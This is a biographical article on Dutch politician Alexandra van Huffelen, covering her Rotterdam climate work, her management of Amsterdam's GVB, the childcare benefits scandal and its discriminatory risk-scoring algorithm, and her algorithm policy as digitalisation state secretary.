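# Alexandra van Huffelen: a career from Rotterdam alderman to Dutch State Secretary for Digitalisation

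## Education, Rotterdam and the Amsterdam transport company, 1968–2020

Alexandra van Huffelen, born in Leiden on 21 July 1968, is a Dutch administrator and politician. From January 2022 to July 2024 she was the state secretary responsible for digital policy, including algorithms and AI. She had spent the previous two years repairing the harm from the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and used software to choose whose applications its staff would check.

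In both posts she was a state secretary, a junior member of the Dutch government who runs part of a ministry's work and answers to parliament for it. Abroad she went by the grander title "Minister for Digitalisation", which is used on the Government of the Netherlands' English profile page, *Alexandra van Huffelen*. The Delphi Economic Forum's conference biography, *Alexandra van Huffelen*, describes her as the first Dutch minister with a post devoted to the digital transition. Little in her career before 2020 suggested she would take such a post. She had worked on energy, climate adaptation and public transport, mostly as a manager.

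Van Huffelen joined her party, the social-liberal D66 (Democrats 66), in 1989, while still a student. D66 follows the principle of one member, one vote in its internal decisions, so ordinary members choose the party's chair. She stood for that post twice, eleven years apart.

### Public administration and energy

Van Huffelen's father was a professor of clinical neurophysiology. She finished school in Leiden in 1986 and studied public administration at Leiden University and Erasmus University Rotterdam, graduating in 1992. These dates come from her official CV, *Alexandra van Huffelen*, published by the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of parliament. The biography on Radboud University's *Executive board* page also lists Aarhus in Denmark, which is not in the CV. In 1993 she completed a course in public finance for senior civil servants.

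She started work in 1992 at the Ministry of Housing, Spatial Planning and the Environment, where she held several posts. In 1997, before she was thirty, she became director of the project office for Energy 2050, a sustainable energy project. In 2000 she moved to the energy company Essent, where she worked for a decade in the Netherlands and abroad. Her last post there was director of sustainable energy.

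Staff morale fell under her management at Essent, and an internal evaluation named her leadership style as the cause. She has since acknowledged that she pushed people too hard to bring costs down. In an interview with Radboud University's independent magazine on her first day at the university, Vox's *Alexandra van Huffelen* (2025), she traced the mistake to her student years, when, she said, everyone admired chief executives like Jack Welch of General Electric. She said she had tried Welch's method and it did not work, but did not specify which of his practices she had copied. She concluded that "in a large organisation you can't solve everything top-down", and that trying to do so often produces the opposite of what the manager wants. She still described herself as ambitious and at times impatient. This is her own account, some fifteen years later, and the interview includes nobody who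 worked under her at Essent.

Alongside these jobs she held supervisory posts, and she held several positions at once throughout her career. Between 1995 and 2012 she sat on boards including those of the Brabant Orchestra, a group of nursing homes and the municipal utility of Bremen in Germany. She later chaired the supervisory board of a guarantee fund for the care sector and was vice-chair of the Catharina Hospital's supervisory board in Eindhoven.

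### Alderman in Rotterdam, 2010–2014

In May 2010 she became an alderman (*wethouder*) in Rotterdam. A mayor and a handful of aldermen form the executive of a Dutch city, and each alderman is responsible for a set of policy areas, so the job is more like a minister's than a councillor's. Van Huffelen was responsible for sustainability, the inner city and outdoor public space. She also sometimes stood in for the mayor. A photo caption in The Daily Herald's *Alexandra van Huffelen State Secretary Kingdom Relations* describes her as acting mayor at the city's 2012 Summer Carnival.

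Water was the main issue in her portfolio. Most of Rotterdam inside the dikes lies well below sea level, as low as 6.67 metres below the Dutch reference level, and only pumping keeps it dry. The main port and some residential districts lie outside the dikes. The city council had adopted the Rotterdam Climate Proof programme in 2008, two years before she arrived. The programme's main product, the City of Rotterdam's *Rotterdam Climate Change Adaptation Strategy*, appeared in 2013, during her term. She and the mayor, Ahmed Aboutaleb, signed its foreword.

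The strategy kept the existing storm surge barriers, dikes, sewers and pumping stations as the base and added many small measures. Outside the dikes, where floods cannot be ruled out, it proposed flood-proof buildings and public spaces, and floating communities. Inside them, it aimed to restore the city's "sponge function" by catching rain on roofs, in gardens and in squares and releasing it slowly, so that a cloudburst does not overwhelm the sewers. The city meant to combine these measures with building and maintenance work that was already planned, which keeps the extra cost down but makes their pace depend on other people's plans.

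The target was a "climate proof" city by 2025. According to the foreword, this meant that measures would by then ensure that climate change caused each area as little disruption and as much benefit as possible, and that all spatial planning took foreseeable change into account. The definition contains no number, so there is no clear way to judge success. An implementation plan, which did not yet exist, was to set priorities and a timetable.

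She and Aboutaleb also promoted climate adaptation as a business opportunity. According to the climate strategy, the field provided 3,600 jobs in the region, which accounted for 17% of Dutch production in hydraulic engineering. Those jobs already existed when the strategy was published, so press coverage at the time was wrong to present them as a direct gain from it.

The best-known project was the water square on the Benthemplein. Van Huffelen showed it to Hein van Iersel, who described how it works in *Komende periode moet Rotterdams areaal groen op daken verdubbelen*, a magazine interview from early 2014. Rain from the surrounding blocks of flats collects temporarily on and under the square, which can hold about 1.7 million litres, instead of running into the sewer. In dry weather the system is not visible, and people use the square for basketball and skating. On the day of the interview,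 she also had an invitation to appear on the BBC's *Newsnight* to discuss flooding around London.

The other showpiece was green roofs, which have a layer of plants that holds rainwater and insulates the building. She told van Iersel that their area had grown from 40,000 to 160,000 square metres during her term, and that she was willing to aim for another doubling in the next four years. Several other counts exist, and they are not all consistent.

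Reporting from the time supports the starting figure. At the end of 2010, *Rotterdam maakt werk van groene daken*, in the trade magazine Vakblad de Hovenier, reported that just over 40,000 square metres of green roof had been laid in the previous two years, about 5,000 of them on municipal buildings, and forecast 80,000 by the end of 2011. The later figures are harder to reconcile. Daniël Goedbloed, a water manager for the city, wrote in the same magazine in 2013 that Rotterdam had laid more than 130,000 square metres in almost five years, counting from 2008. Late that year, in a column in the magazine Stad en Groen, Van Huffelen claimed 140,000 for the three and a half years of her own term and predicted 160,000 by the end of 2014. A few months later she said 160,000 had already been reached.

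Most likely, all these numbers are running totals since 2008, and in her column she attributed the whole total to her term. If so, the area built under her was closer to 100,000 square metres than 140,000. That would still be at least a tripling, and the figure she gave van Iersel describes it fairly, allowing for a few months' difference.

Van Huffelen inherited the green roof programme and expanded it, partly through a contract to put 25,000 square metres of green roof on municipal property. Goedbloed traced the policy to a municipal water plan of 2007, and the programme started in 2008 with a subsidy of up to €30 per square metre. Goedbloed also had a reservation about how much the roofs helped the sewers. The city had invited companies to design a light, affordable roof that could hold 25 millimetres of rain and release it over one or two days, but no bidder managed to do so. If all 160,000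 square metres of green roof had met that standard, they would have held about 4 million litres, a little more than twice the capacity of the Benthemplein square.

The column in Stad en Groen best shows how she thought about governing the city. She listed more than 6,500 extra trees and 75 neighbourhood and vegetable gardens, but gave residents most of the credit and argued that people take responsibility for their surroundings when government occasionally steps back. After Essent, this seems like a deliberate change of method, though she did not make the connection herself. The approach also cost the city little. She liked to show visitors the DakAkker, a rooftop farm of about 1,000 square metres on an old office block, which was part of a scheme in which the city mainly arranged permits and brought parties together. The Rotterdam Food Council, set up around the same time to advise the city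 on food, had no development budget and received only civil servants' working hours.

In 2013, while still alderman, she ran for chair of D66. The party chair runs the organisation and its finances but does not lead the party in parliament. She narrowly lost the members' vote. She stayed active in the party as treasurer of its Rotterdam chapter and, from 2015 to 2019, as chair of its national fundraising committee. She ran for party chair again in 2024 and won.

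### Running GVB, 2014–2020

She went from Rotterdam to Amsterdam in 2014 to become managing director of GVB, the city-owned company that runs the metro, trams, buses and ferries. She was the first woman in the post and later told Vox that she did not know much about public transport when she started.

Her main task was to help GVB absorb a €65 million cut in its subsidy over ten years. In her first full year, DutchNews' *Schiphol airport must be linked by metro to Amsterdam* (2015) reported that the subsidy would fall to €36 million from "€1,000m", which must be a misprint for €100 million. The company's concession also required passenger numbers to rise by a third, from 750,000 to one million. In response, GVB concentrated on its busiest and most profitable lines and dropped quieter stops and some bus and tram routes.

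An important task for GVB under Van Huffelen was to make the North–South line, a new metro under the old city, work as part of a network by the time it opened in July 2018. She had no part in the decision to build it. A line on this route appeared in a plan from 1968, and the city council gave final approval in 2002. Construction took sixteen years, stopping for a time in 2008 after houses on the Vijzelgracht subsided, and the budget rose from €1.4 billion to €3.1 billion.

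The new network was shaped like a fishbone, with the metro as its spine. Trams and buses that had run through to the centre now fed passengers into the metro. GVB buses stopped using the IJ tunnel, which links the northern districts to the rest of the city. Critics expected more transfers and longer walks. GVB replied that 80% of passengers would be able to reach more destinations faster and that only 4% would have an extra transfer.

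The city, the regional transport authority and five research institutions studied the impact of the North/South line for four years and published their findings in *De impact van de Noord/Zuidlijn* (2021). In 2019, its first full year, the line carried an average of 105,000 passengers per working day. That was close to the most recent forecast of 121,000 by 2030, but far below older forecasts of 160,000 to 260,000. Passengers rated the line 8.5 out of 10, compared with a national average of 7.7 for public transport.

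Trips within the GVB network became only 43 seconds shorter on average, about 3%, saving a total of 7,500 hours per working day across the city. Passengers near the new stations gained most, especially in the north and around Europaplein. People who lived slightly further from a station often lost time, for instance just north of the IJ, around Dam square and in parts of Nieuw-West. About as many GVB passengers had to change vehicles more often as had to change less often. For the largest group of travellers from the northern side of the region, door-to-door time stayed roughly the same, which is hard to reconcile with GVB's 80%. The researchers warned that road works and diversions during both rounds of measurement may have distorted the comparison in either direction.

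Ridership on GVB's network grew by 3.5 to just over 6% a year from 2014, but hardly faster after the new line opened than before. This was awkward for GVB's finances, because in 2015 the company had been counting on the line for much of the growth it needed. The researchers found that passengers had mostly shifted from bus and tram to metro. They attributed part of the good 2019 figures to a strong economy, tourism and a steep rise in parking charges that April. One benefit was that 7% fewer buses and trams took up street space, while the total number of seats on offer stayed about the same. Overall, the researchers judged the line's effect positive but limited, and uneven across districts.

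Van Huffelen wanted more metro lines long before these results were in. In February 2015, three years before the North–South line opened, she called for an east–west line from the IJburg district to Schiphol airport. She argued that Amsterdam now knew how to dig a tunnel and that the European Central Bank's bond purchases would make borrowing for large projects cheaper than ever. She repeated the call in 2017 with a worked-out route. According to NL Times' *Second new subway line needed to keep up with Amsterdam's growth*, the line would run for 18.8 kilometres under the Prinsengracht and the Overtoom and cost between €7 billion and €7.7 billion, or roughly €400 million per kilometre. At the same time, GVB recommended two cheaper projects, an extension of the North–South line to Schiphol and a link from Central Station to Isolatorweg in the west.

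The city did not follow her order of priorities. In 2021 *De impact van de Noord/Zuidlijn* listed two concrete metro projects under study: an extension of the North–South line beyond Schiphol to Hoofddorp, and the stretch between Isolatorweg and Central Station. These match GVB's two smaller proposals, but the list did not include the east–west line, which GVB had put first.

The way Amsterdam governed its public transport also changed in these years. By October 2021, the regional transport authority, Vervoerregio Amsterdam (2021), was introducing a new division of responsibilities for the concession with GVB and the city, on the advice of Pedro Peters. NRC (2024) later reported on GVB staff who objected to heavy workloads, neglected safety rules and timetables too tight to allow a breather. By then another director had been running GVB for some time, and the figures NRC cited on vacancies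 and fare dodging came from the annual report for 2023, so they are not evidence about Van Huffelen's term.

For her years at GVB, Van Huffelen's official CV lists a seat on the board of the international association of public transport companies and a role in negotiating the transport chapter of the national Climate Agreement in 2018 and 2019. Neither the CV nor Radboud University's biography lists a digital project at GVB.

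### The Senate, 2019–2020

On 11 June 2019, Van Huffelen took a seat for D66 in the Senate, the upper house of the Dutch parliament, and kept her job at GVB. Senators serve part-time and commonly hold other jobs. Members of the provincial councils elect them, and they vote on bills that the lower house has already passed. Her portfolio covered economic affairs and climate, care, and taxation.

She held her Senate seat for less than eight months. Members of the Dutch government may not sit in parliament, so she gave up the seat on 29 January 2020 to become State Secretary for Finance. She also left GVB that day.

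## State Secretary for Finance: repairing the childcare benefits scandal, 2020–2022

In January 2020 Van Huffelen took up a post created because of the childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*). For years the tax authority had stopped parents' childcare benefit and demanded back what it had already paid. Families fell into debt, and some people lost their homes or jobs. Her main task was to identify the people the state had wronged and compensate them.

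### The childcare benefits scandal

Childcare benefit covers part of the cost of daycare or a childminder. Benefits (*Toeslagen*), then a department of the tax authority, paid it monthly in advance, based on the income, hours and costs parents had entered, and set the final amount after the year ended. If the childcare provider had sent no annual statement, or one that differed significantly from the application, Benefits wrote to the parents for evidence. Parents who did not reply got a reminder and then a "stop letter". Sandra Palmen, the state secretary now in charge of the recovery operation, put the number of initial letters at about 193,000 a year on average between 2007 and 2018 (*Antwoord van staatssecretaris Palmen (Financiën)*, 2026).

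Some parents rightly had to repay money, for instance because their income had risen. But Benefits took an "all or nothing" approach to errors. An official guide for victims, Herstel Toeslagen's *Catshuis Childcare Benefit Scheme*, gives the example of parents who had to repay a whole year's benefit because the receipt for one month was missing. A parent receiving €1,000 a month would have to repay €12,000 because €1,000 was undocumented.

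The search for fraud made this worse. Teams known as CAF investigated childcare providers and childminding agencies, and Benefits stopped payments to their customers before assessing the evidence in each case. Officials accepted that this would also hit law-abiding parents. Parents they judged to have acted with malice or gross negligence could not get a payment plan. DutchNews.nl's *Civil servants 'promised immunity from disciplinary action' over childcare scandal* (2020) describes the case of Angela Sanches, a mother of two from Rotterdam, who was left with €100,000 of debt after her childcare provider claimed benefits fraudulently and the tax authority held her liable.

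*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), published by a House of Representatives committee on 17 December, concluded that the state had breached basic principles of the rule of law and that parents "never had a chance". The committee blamed the tax authority for its treatment of parents, the cabinet and parliament for passing a rigid law without a hardship clause, and the administrative courts for upholding the law's ruthless application until October 2019. It also found that parliament had repeatedly received incomplete, inaccurate or late information.

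The cabinet resigned over the affair on 15 January 2021 but stayed on for almost a year as a caretaker cabinet with less political freedom. Van Huffelen stayed in office throughout. The committee whose report led to the resignation had not investigated the use of nationality in risk profiles, which was outside its remit, so the report had little to do with the software that later made the scandal known abroad.

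### A tax authority split in three

Menno Snel, the state secretary responsible for the tax authority, had resigned over the scandal in December 2019. Wopke Hoekstra, the finance minister, responded by splitting the authority into taxes, benefits and customs, each with its own director-general. He explained why in a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de minister van Financiën* (2020). The authority had some 30,000 staff and almost 900 computer applications, many outdated. Collecting taxes, paying benefits and inspecting goods also required different attitudes, which he thought no longer fitted in one organisation.

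The cabinet replaced Snel with two state secretaries from D66. Hans Vijlbrief, a former treasurer-general at the ministry, took charge of taxation. Van Huffelen, who came from GVB, took on benefits, customs and the compensation of parents. The tax news service Nextens considered hers the more sensitive portfolio. She was also to begin reforming the benefits system.

In their first joint letter, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2020), they qualified the split, saying they would separate the services only where it made sense because taxes and benefits relied on the same income data. A separate crisis organisation had begun working on compensation on 24 February 2020, alongside the department that had caused the harm.

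### The risk classification model

In October 2021 Amnesty International published *Xenophobic Machines*, a report on Benefits' selection software. Amnesty argued that using nationality as a risk factor amounted to racial profiling, and that parents could not find out why a self-learning system had selected them. It wanted governments to stop using nationality and ethnicity to score people's fraud risk, and to assess how such systems would affect human rights before introducing them.

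The MP Renske Leijten asked for the model itself the next day. A month later Van Huffelen sent parliament more than seventy internal documents with an explanatory letter, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). She wrote that she could not share the model because nobody could turn an IT application into readable documents at the press of a button.

Benefits used the model from April 2013 to November 2019, for childcare benefit and rent benefit. Staff built it from a list of possible risk indicators and from past applications that colleagues had checked by hand and found correct or incorrect. The software gave more weight to indicators that distinguished the incorrect applications well from the correct ones. For example, a small parental contribution to the childcare bill weighed heavily because staff had often found errors in such applications.

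Over the years Benefits updated the model with thousands of new examples, including applications the model had selected. This can create a feedback loop, because the more often staff check a certain group, the more of its errors they find and feed back into the model. Benefits also added randomly selected applications, which counteracts the effect, though Van Huffelen did not say what share of the examples was random.

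Each month, before payment, the software read all draft decisions with the applicants' income, household and childcare costs. Benefits added further data, such as the number of people registered at the address. Other indicators for childcare benefit included the type of care, its distance from home, existing benefit debts, the parent's age and number of children, and whether the parent had a partner. The software used all this data to calculate a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2.

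Staff manually checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for. They saw neither the score nor why an application had been selected. This may have kept the score from prejudicing them, but it also meant they could not tell parents what had looked wrong. Meanwhile, new applicants waited a month, and sometimes several, for their first payment. People who already received the benefit kept their old amount but had to wait for any increase. If they did not send documents, or Benefits failed to record them properly, it wrongly corrected their benefit.

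One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and not having it raised the score. Benefits had included this indicator because of a fraud case involving Bulgarians at the time, and because staff said they found more errors in applications from people without Dutch nationality. The deputy ombudsman had questioned the indicator in 2013. Benefits removed it for childcare benefit in October 2018 and for rent benefit after April 2019, by which time it had little predictive value.

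The model counted people with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch. In May 2020, the tax authority admitted that it had subjected 11,000 people to extra scrutiny because of their dual nationality. That scrutiny cannot have come from the model's nationality indicator and more likely came from fraud investigations by officials.

People without Dutch nationality, single parents, city dwellers and families with incomes below €20,000 were overrepresented among the 1,000 highest scores for childcare benefit. Van Huffelen attributed this partly to demography, since people on low incomes receive the highest benefits, but wrote that she could not rule out bias. She acknowledged that Benefits had evaluated the model's technical performance and financial yield without thinking enough about its purpose or overall results.

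Still, the model accounts for only part of the scandal. It influenced whom Benefits checked before payment, but officials chose the targets of the CAF investigations, discrepancies with providers' statements triggered the year-end letters, and strict application of the law turned small errors into full repayment. The state also recognises victims going back to 2005, eight years before the model existed. Van Huffelen did not use any of this to excuse the model. She wrote that Benefits had meant the checks to catch errors early and prevent large reclaims, but that under such a harsh system the checks often led to large reclaims.

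Benefits stopped running the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff for objections and complaints. It abandoned the model permanently in July 2020 because it did not comply with European privacy law. The privacy assessment that should have come first was not ready until March 2021.

Also in July 2020, the Data Protection Authority (AP), the Dutch privacy regulator, concluded that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. In December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this, for keeping records of dual nationality that it should have deleted years earlier, and for using nationality to track organised fraud. By then Benefits had tested a replacement on 500 rent benefit applications. The replacement used fixed indicators without learned weights, and staff knew why they were looking at a case and told the applicant. Van Huffelen later used the affair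 as her main argument for regulating algorithms.

### From the prosecutors to the Catshuis scheme

In May 2020, less than four months into the job, Van Huffelen and Vijlbrief asked the public prosecution service to investigate whether tax officials should face charges of systematic discrimination and extortion. The request broke sharply with the previous leadership's approach. According to RTL Nieuws, a former head of the tax authority had agreed to shield three senior employees from disciplinary action if they cooperated with an internal inquiry. In January 2021 the prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation.

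That autumn, after pressure from the MP Pieter Omtzigt, she sent parliament an internal memo from March 2017 advising Benefits to compensate a group of parents, as Nextens reported. Sandra Palmen, then a lawyer in the department and now the state secretary for the recovery, wrote the memo. The accounting firm PwC later established that 24 officials had known about it, but did not establish why it never reached the department's leadership.

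Compensation was slow. The cabinet had set aside €500 million, but by December 2020 the recovery organisation had helped only the 430 parents in the most acute trouble. In the lower house, the Tweede Kamer, one MP claimed that a collection held with the Socialist Party could help about as many families in a few weeks. The comparison was unfair, since the collection came to about €125 per family, but it showed that MPs had little patience left.

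Five days after the inquiry's report, Van Huffelen announced a different approach, which became known as the Catshuis scheme after the prime minister's official residence. She and her colleague at Social Affairs, Bas van 't Wout, set it out in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën en Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020). Every affected parent would get €30,000 before a full assessment of the case. The first payments would follow in January, and all parents would have an offer by May 2021. To qualify, parents had to have lost at least €1,500, and each household could receive the money only once. Parents with greater losses kept the right to a full assessment and a higher amount, while any who turned out to have lost less could keep the difference.

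Creditors could seize the €30,000 compensation. On 18 January 2021, three days after the cabinet resigned, Van Huffelen announced that the tax authority and Benefits would cancel affected parents' outstanding debts, and she asked other large creditors to do the same. The cancellation made the compensation worth more to parents with tax debts than to those who had borrowed from a bank or their family to pay the authority back.

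Later in 2021 she presented a plan for the children of affected parents. Each child would get €2,000 to €10,000, depending on age, and psychological help if needed. The cabinet expected about 95,000 children to qualify. According to NL Times' *Children hurt in tax office benefits scandal will get compensation*, the plan was part of a €1.3 billion package that also covered some 9,000 former partners and an estimated 22,000 people who had problems with other benefits. No part of the package could start without legislation. In February 2022, after she had left the post, officials at the Ministerie van Financiën (2022) were still advising her successor on how to put the children's scheme into law.

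### Speed against accuracy

A flat payment is fast because nobody has to calculate the damage first. Suppose Benefits wrongly reclaimed €2,000 from one parent, while another lost €60,000 in repayments and related damage. With individual assessment, both wait until someone has examined their files, then get roughly what the state owes them. With a flat payment, both get €30,000 after a quick check. The first parent gets fifteen times the amount reclaimed, and the second still has to wait for the remaining €30,000. A third parent, whose benefits were correctly reclaimed, may also pass the check and keep the money.

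The initial check was deliberately light. According to a document on the parliamentary platform 1848, a parent qualified automatically if officials had labelled them malicious or grossly negligent and had reclaimed at least €1,500. At this stage, the recovery organisation did not examine whether the label had been justified, or whether a reclaim was justified if it followed an investigation comparable to the best-known CAF case. All other applications were checked manually.

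Van Huffelen and Van 't Wout told parliament that some recipients would not have qualified after a full assessment, and that they were taking this risk deliberately. They wanted to begin restoring trust in government as well as compensate for damage. There was a good case for no longer demanding full proof first from parents who had waited years while the authority asked for ever more evidence. The scheme was also much faster than what came before it. In a later Tweede Kamer debate, an MP who praised Van Huffelen's efforts said 20,000 parents had received €30,000 each. Those payments alone came to €600 million, more than the entire original budget.

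The €30,000 payment was only a first step for the parents who had suffered most. Don Ceder, a lawyer for 15 victims, said the damage went far beyond the benefit itself, since some people had lost their homes and built up other debts, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit scandal victims to get €30,000 compensation*. These parents still needed a full assessment, and the recovery organisation also had to handle a growing number of applications.

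### Results to 2026

When Van Huffelen announced the scheme, about 9,000 families were eligible, according to DutchNews.nl, though the total was still unclear. A year later, 49,159 parents had registered, according to Herstel Toeslagen (2021). Some of this growth was inevitable because nobody had known how many victims there were, but the €30,000 payment also gave people a strong reason to apply. In 2021 Van Huffelen warned on television that compensating everyone could take "a very long time", according to NL Times' *Compensation for victims of childcare benefits scandal can take a long time*. By then the cabinet had raised the budget from €500 million to €5 billion.

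The recovery organisation finished assessing all of the more than 69,000 applications at the end of 2025, according to a government letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2026). The backlog then moved to claims for additional damage. By March 2026, about 19,000 parents had filed such claims and around 3,300 had received a settlement or decision, according to Palmen's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). Palmen admitted in the letter that repeated changes to the damage schemes had led some parents to wait for a better one.

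These later delays arose mostly under Van Huffelen's successors. In September 2026 the foundation that handles most of the damage claims was settling about 300 a month but needed to settle at least 675 to meet the cabinet's end-of-2027 target, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Parents were also angry that month that a promised review of all cases in which children had gone into care would not happen for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026).

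The most serious criticism of the recovery goes back to her term. In June 2026 NRC reported, citing seven sources and internal documents, that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people who had received compensation were not victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises the findings in English. At €30,000 or more each, the payments to this group came to at least €600 million. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the errors had also delayed help for real victims and that the cabinet had no plans to reclaim the money.

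Most of the dispute is about letters in which Benefits asked parents for evidence. It had cut off many parents because they had not responded. In 2020 the ministry decided to believe parents who said no letter had arrived, and to recognise them as victims, if the recovery organisation could find no copy. At the time, officials widely assumed that the old records were incomplete. In the summer of 2024 they learned of a database of letters sent and replies received, and government auditors later found its entries consistent.

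Palmen rejected NRC's figure of 20,000 in July 2026. She argued that the database shows only that a standard letter was sent, not how the parent reacted, and that the same parent may have been a victim for other reasons. That is true, but the recovery organisation did not look for other reasons once it had accepted that a letter was missing, so nobody knows how often they existed. Palmen also acknowledged that 87% of parents had responded to the letters or reminders, and that Benefits was unlikely to have lost replies on a large scale. The figure remains unproven, but her answers make it hard to believe that the number of wrongful payments was small. Only reassessing every case could settle the number, and she has ruled that out as impractical and too distressing for parents.

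Responsibility is divided. The decision to rely on parents' accounts was made in 2020, when Van Huffelen was in charge, and had broad support in parliament. Concrete evidence about the database emerged more than two years after she left the post, and her successors decided not to apply it to past cases. NRC's sources said officials had warned from the beginning that many parents had in fact received letters, but it is unclear whether those warnings reached her. She does not appear to have responded publicly to the report. Her defence from December 2020, that the cabinet knowingly accepted some wrongful payments for the sake of speed, answers part of the criticism. But although she had told parliament to expect some undeserving recipients, she had not said they might make up almost half.

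## State Secretary for Kingdom Relations and Digitalisation, 2022–2024

On 10 January 2022 Van Huffelen moved from Finance to the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations, as state secretary in Mark Rutte's fourth cabinet. She had no technical background, but she had spent two years dealing with the benefits scandal.

She made the connection herself in a lecture at Leiden University, according to the university weekly Mare. She told about sixty students and other listeners that the scandal's problems had largely arisen from an algorithm that treated people with certain characteristics as suspects in advance. This overstates the software's role, since the fraud investigations and the harsh law did much of the damage without it.

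### The post

According to the official task list published by the Eerste Kamer, she was responsible for the government's IT service organisations, passports and identity cards, the population register, open data and the digital security of government. She also had to ensure transparency and standards for algorithms in government and society, and was the contact for a new algorithm supervisor. The IT trade magazine Computable expected her main job to be keeping government IT on course. It also reported that she had the title of minister abroad because she would represent the Netherlands in EU talks on digital strategy.

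At home Van Huffelen had less authority than her title suggests. She shared responsibility for disinformation with the interior minister, Hanke Bruins Slot, and for cybersecurity with the justice minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz. During Van Huffelen's first months in office, Van Weerdenburg, an MP for the right-wing populist PVV, welcomed the new post but regretted that its holder had to divide her attention between digital policy and Kingdom Relations, and that a state secretary could not force ministers in the cabinet to comply, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022). The lack of power over ministers mattered more in practice, because she had to ask other ministries for nearly everything she wanted from them.

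Her programme was the 2022 work agenda on value-driven digitalisation. It covered non-regulatory policy, such as the algorithm register, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024). She also used it to answer MPs who wanted a framework for weighing privacy against convenience or efficiency. She told them the first step in such a framework should be to ask whether a task needs an algorithm at all.

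### The audit of nine algorithms

In May 2022, four months into Van Huffelen's term, the Dutch court of audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) published *Algoritmes getoetst*, which tested nine government algorithms on governance, model and data, privacy, IT management and ethics. Six of the nine failed. The auditors had deliberately picked algorithms with a large impact and a high chance of problems, so the failure rate cannot be generalised to all government algorithms.

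Most of the failings were ordinary. Some organisations had made no proper agreements about what the algorithm should do or how to check it, which is riskiest when an outside company builds or runs it. Some had not settled who could access the data. Some did not check for bias, so they could not know whether the results were equally reliable for everyone. Seven of the nine algorithms were technically simple, such as decision trees that follow the rules of a benefit. One of the algorithms checked photos for identity documents at an agency in Van Huffelen's new portfolio, and another handled rent benefit applications at her old department.

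In letters to parliament, which Computable summarised, Van Huffelen wrote that organisations should test algorithms beforehand and keep examining them during use for data quality, proportionality and possible bias. This was close to what the auditors recommended. She also wanted algorithms to be used more to help people and less to punish them, for instance by identifying benefits they were missing out on. Because several sets of guidelines already existed, she planned to combine them into one implementation framework for government bodies. A first version appeared in 2023.

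The audit also contradicts something she later told MPs. In February 2023 she said that a decision with a direct impact, such as whether someone gets a subsidy, could never rest on an algorithm alone. But the auditors had described a coronavirus support scheme for businesses in which software scored each application and low-risk ones were approved without any official looking at them. The money arrived within five days. Officials reviewed only the high-risk and complex cases, which was sensible because it reserved their attention for applications that might be refused.

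### The algorithm register

The algorithm register is a public list in which government bodies describe the algorithms they use. Van Huffelen wanted it to serve researchers and interest groups as well as citizens, because knowing that an algorithm exists is not enough to understand what it does.

The algorithm register filled slowly and contained 109 algorithms by the debate of 15 February 2023, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023). Bouchallikh, an MP for the green party GroenLinks, pointed out that fewer than 30 came from central government, although the court of audit had counted at least 86 there. Van Huffelen said central government should finish by the end of that year. Fourteen months later, she reported 345 algorithms from 117 organisations, about three each, and a new deadline of the end of 2025, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat*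 (2024).

Van Baarle, an MP for DENK, a party that campaigns against discrimination, repeatedly asked how many high-risk algorithms the government used and how it defined them. Van Huffelen could not give a number, and for the definition she referred to the EU law then under negotiation. Van Baarle found this worrying because ministries had just spent months checking their algorithms for discrimination, at parliament's request, and could have missed some if they did not know which ones they had. Leijten, a Socialist Party MP, added that each ministry used its own definition.

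Van Huffelen had at first resisted an independent review of that exercise, then agreed to one and chose the government's own audit service to do it. Van Baarle objected that this service had audited the tax authority for years without noticing the benefits scandal. She then let MPs propose another reviewer.

The register's main weakness was that nobody had to use it. Van Huffelen agreed that registration should become compulsory, but wanted to wait for the EU law. Koekkoek, of the pro-European party Volt, called this a missed opportunity and suggested passing a short law at once and filling in the details by decree. In April 2024 registration was still voluntary, and algorithms for criminal investigation were exempt. A bill requiring government bodies to explain how they reach decisions, including any use of algorithms, was still out for public consultation. Waiting for the EU law had an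 advantage, since a Dutch law might have needed rewriting within two years. But it also meant relying on central government bodies to register voluntarily, which they had been slow to do.

### A supervisor with or without teeth

The coalition agreement had promised an algorithm supervisor. Van Huffelen placed it inside the privacy regulator, the AP, and it started work in January 2023. Its job was to develop common standards and coordinate with the regulators that already supervised particular sectors. She argued that agricultural algorithms, for example, needed a supervisor who understood agriculture.

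MPs from left and right were disappointed with the algorithm supervisor. Van Baarle called it a supervisor that does not supervise, and Slootweg, a Christian Democrat, thought it was closer to a centre of expertise. Leijten warned that the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) had been short of staff and money for years. She thought the Court of Audit was a more logical choice because it examined the algorithms themselves, about six a year.

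Van Huffelen replied that the AP could investigate any algorithm that processed personal data and impose fines, and she cited the €2.75 million fine for the tax authority, as Computable also reported. This was true but did not answer the criticism, because the AP had imposed that fine under ordinary privacy law more than a year before the new unit existed. She acknowledged in the same debate that there was no legal basis yet for supervising algorithms more broadly. The new unit therefore gave the AP coordination and expertise, but no new power to intervene.

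Its budget doubled in 2024 and would be €3.6 million in the following years, according to Valize, a PVV MP. The AP also had to publish an analysis of algorithmic risks in the Netherlands twice a year.

### The EU AI Act

The widely awaited EU AI Act imposes stricter rules on AI systems that pose greater risks. It bans some uses and sets conditions for high-risk ones, such as checking benefit claims or screening job applications.

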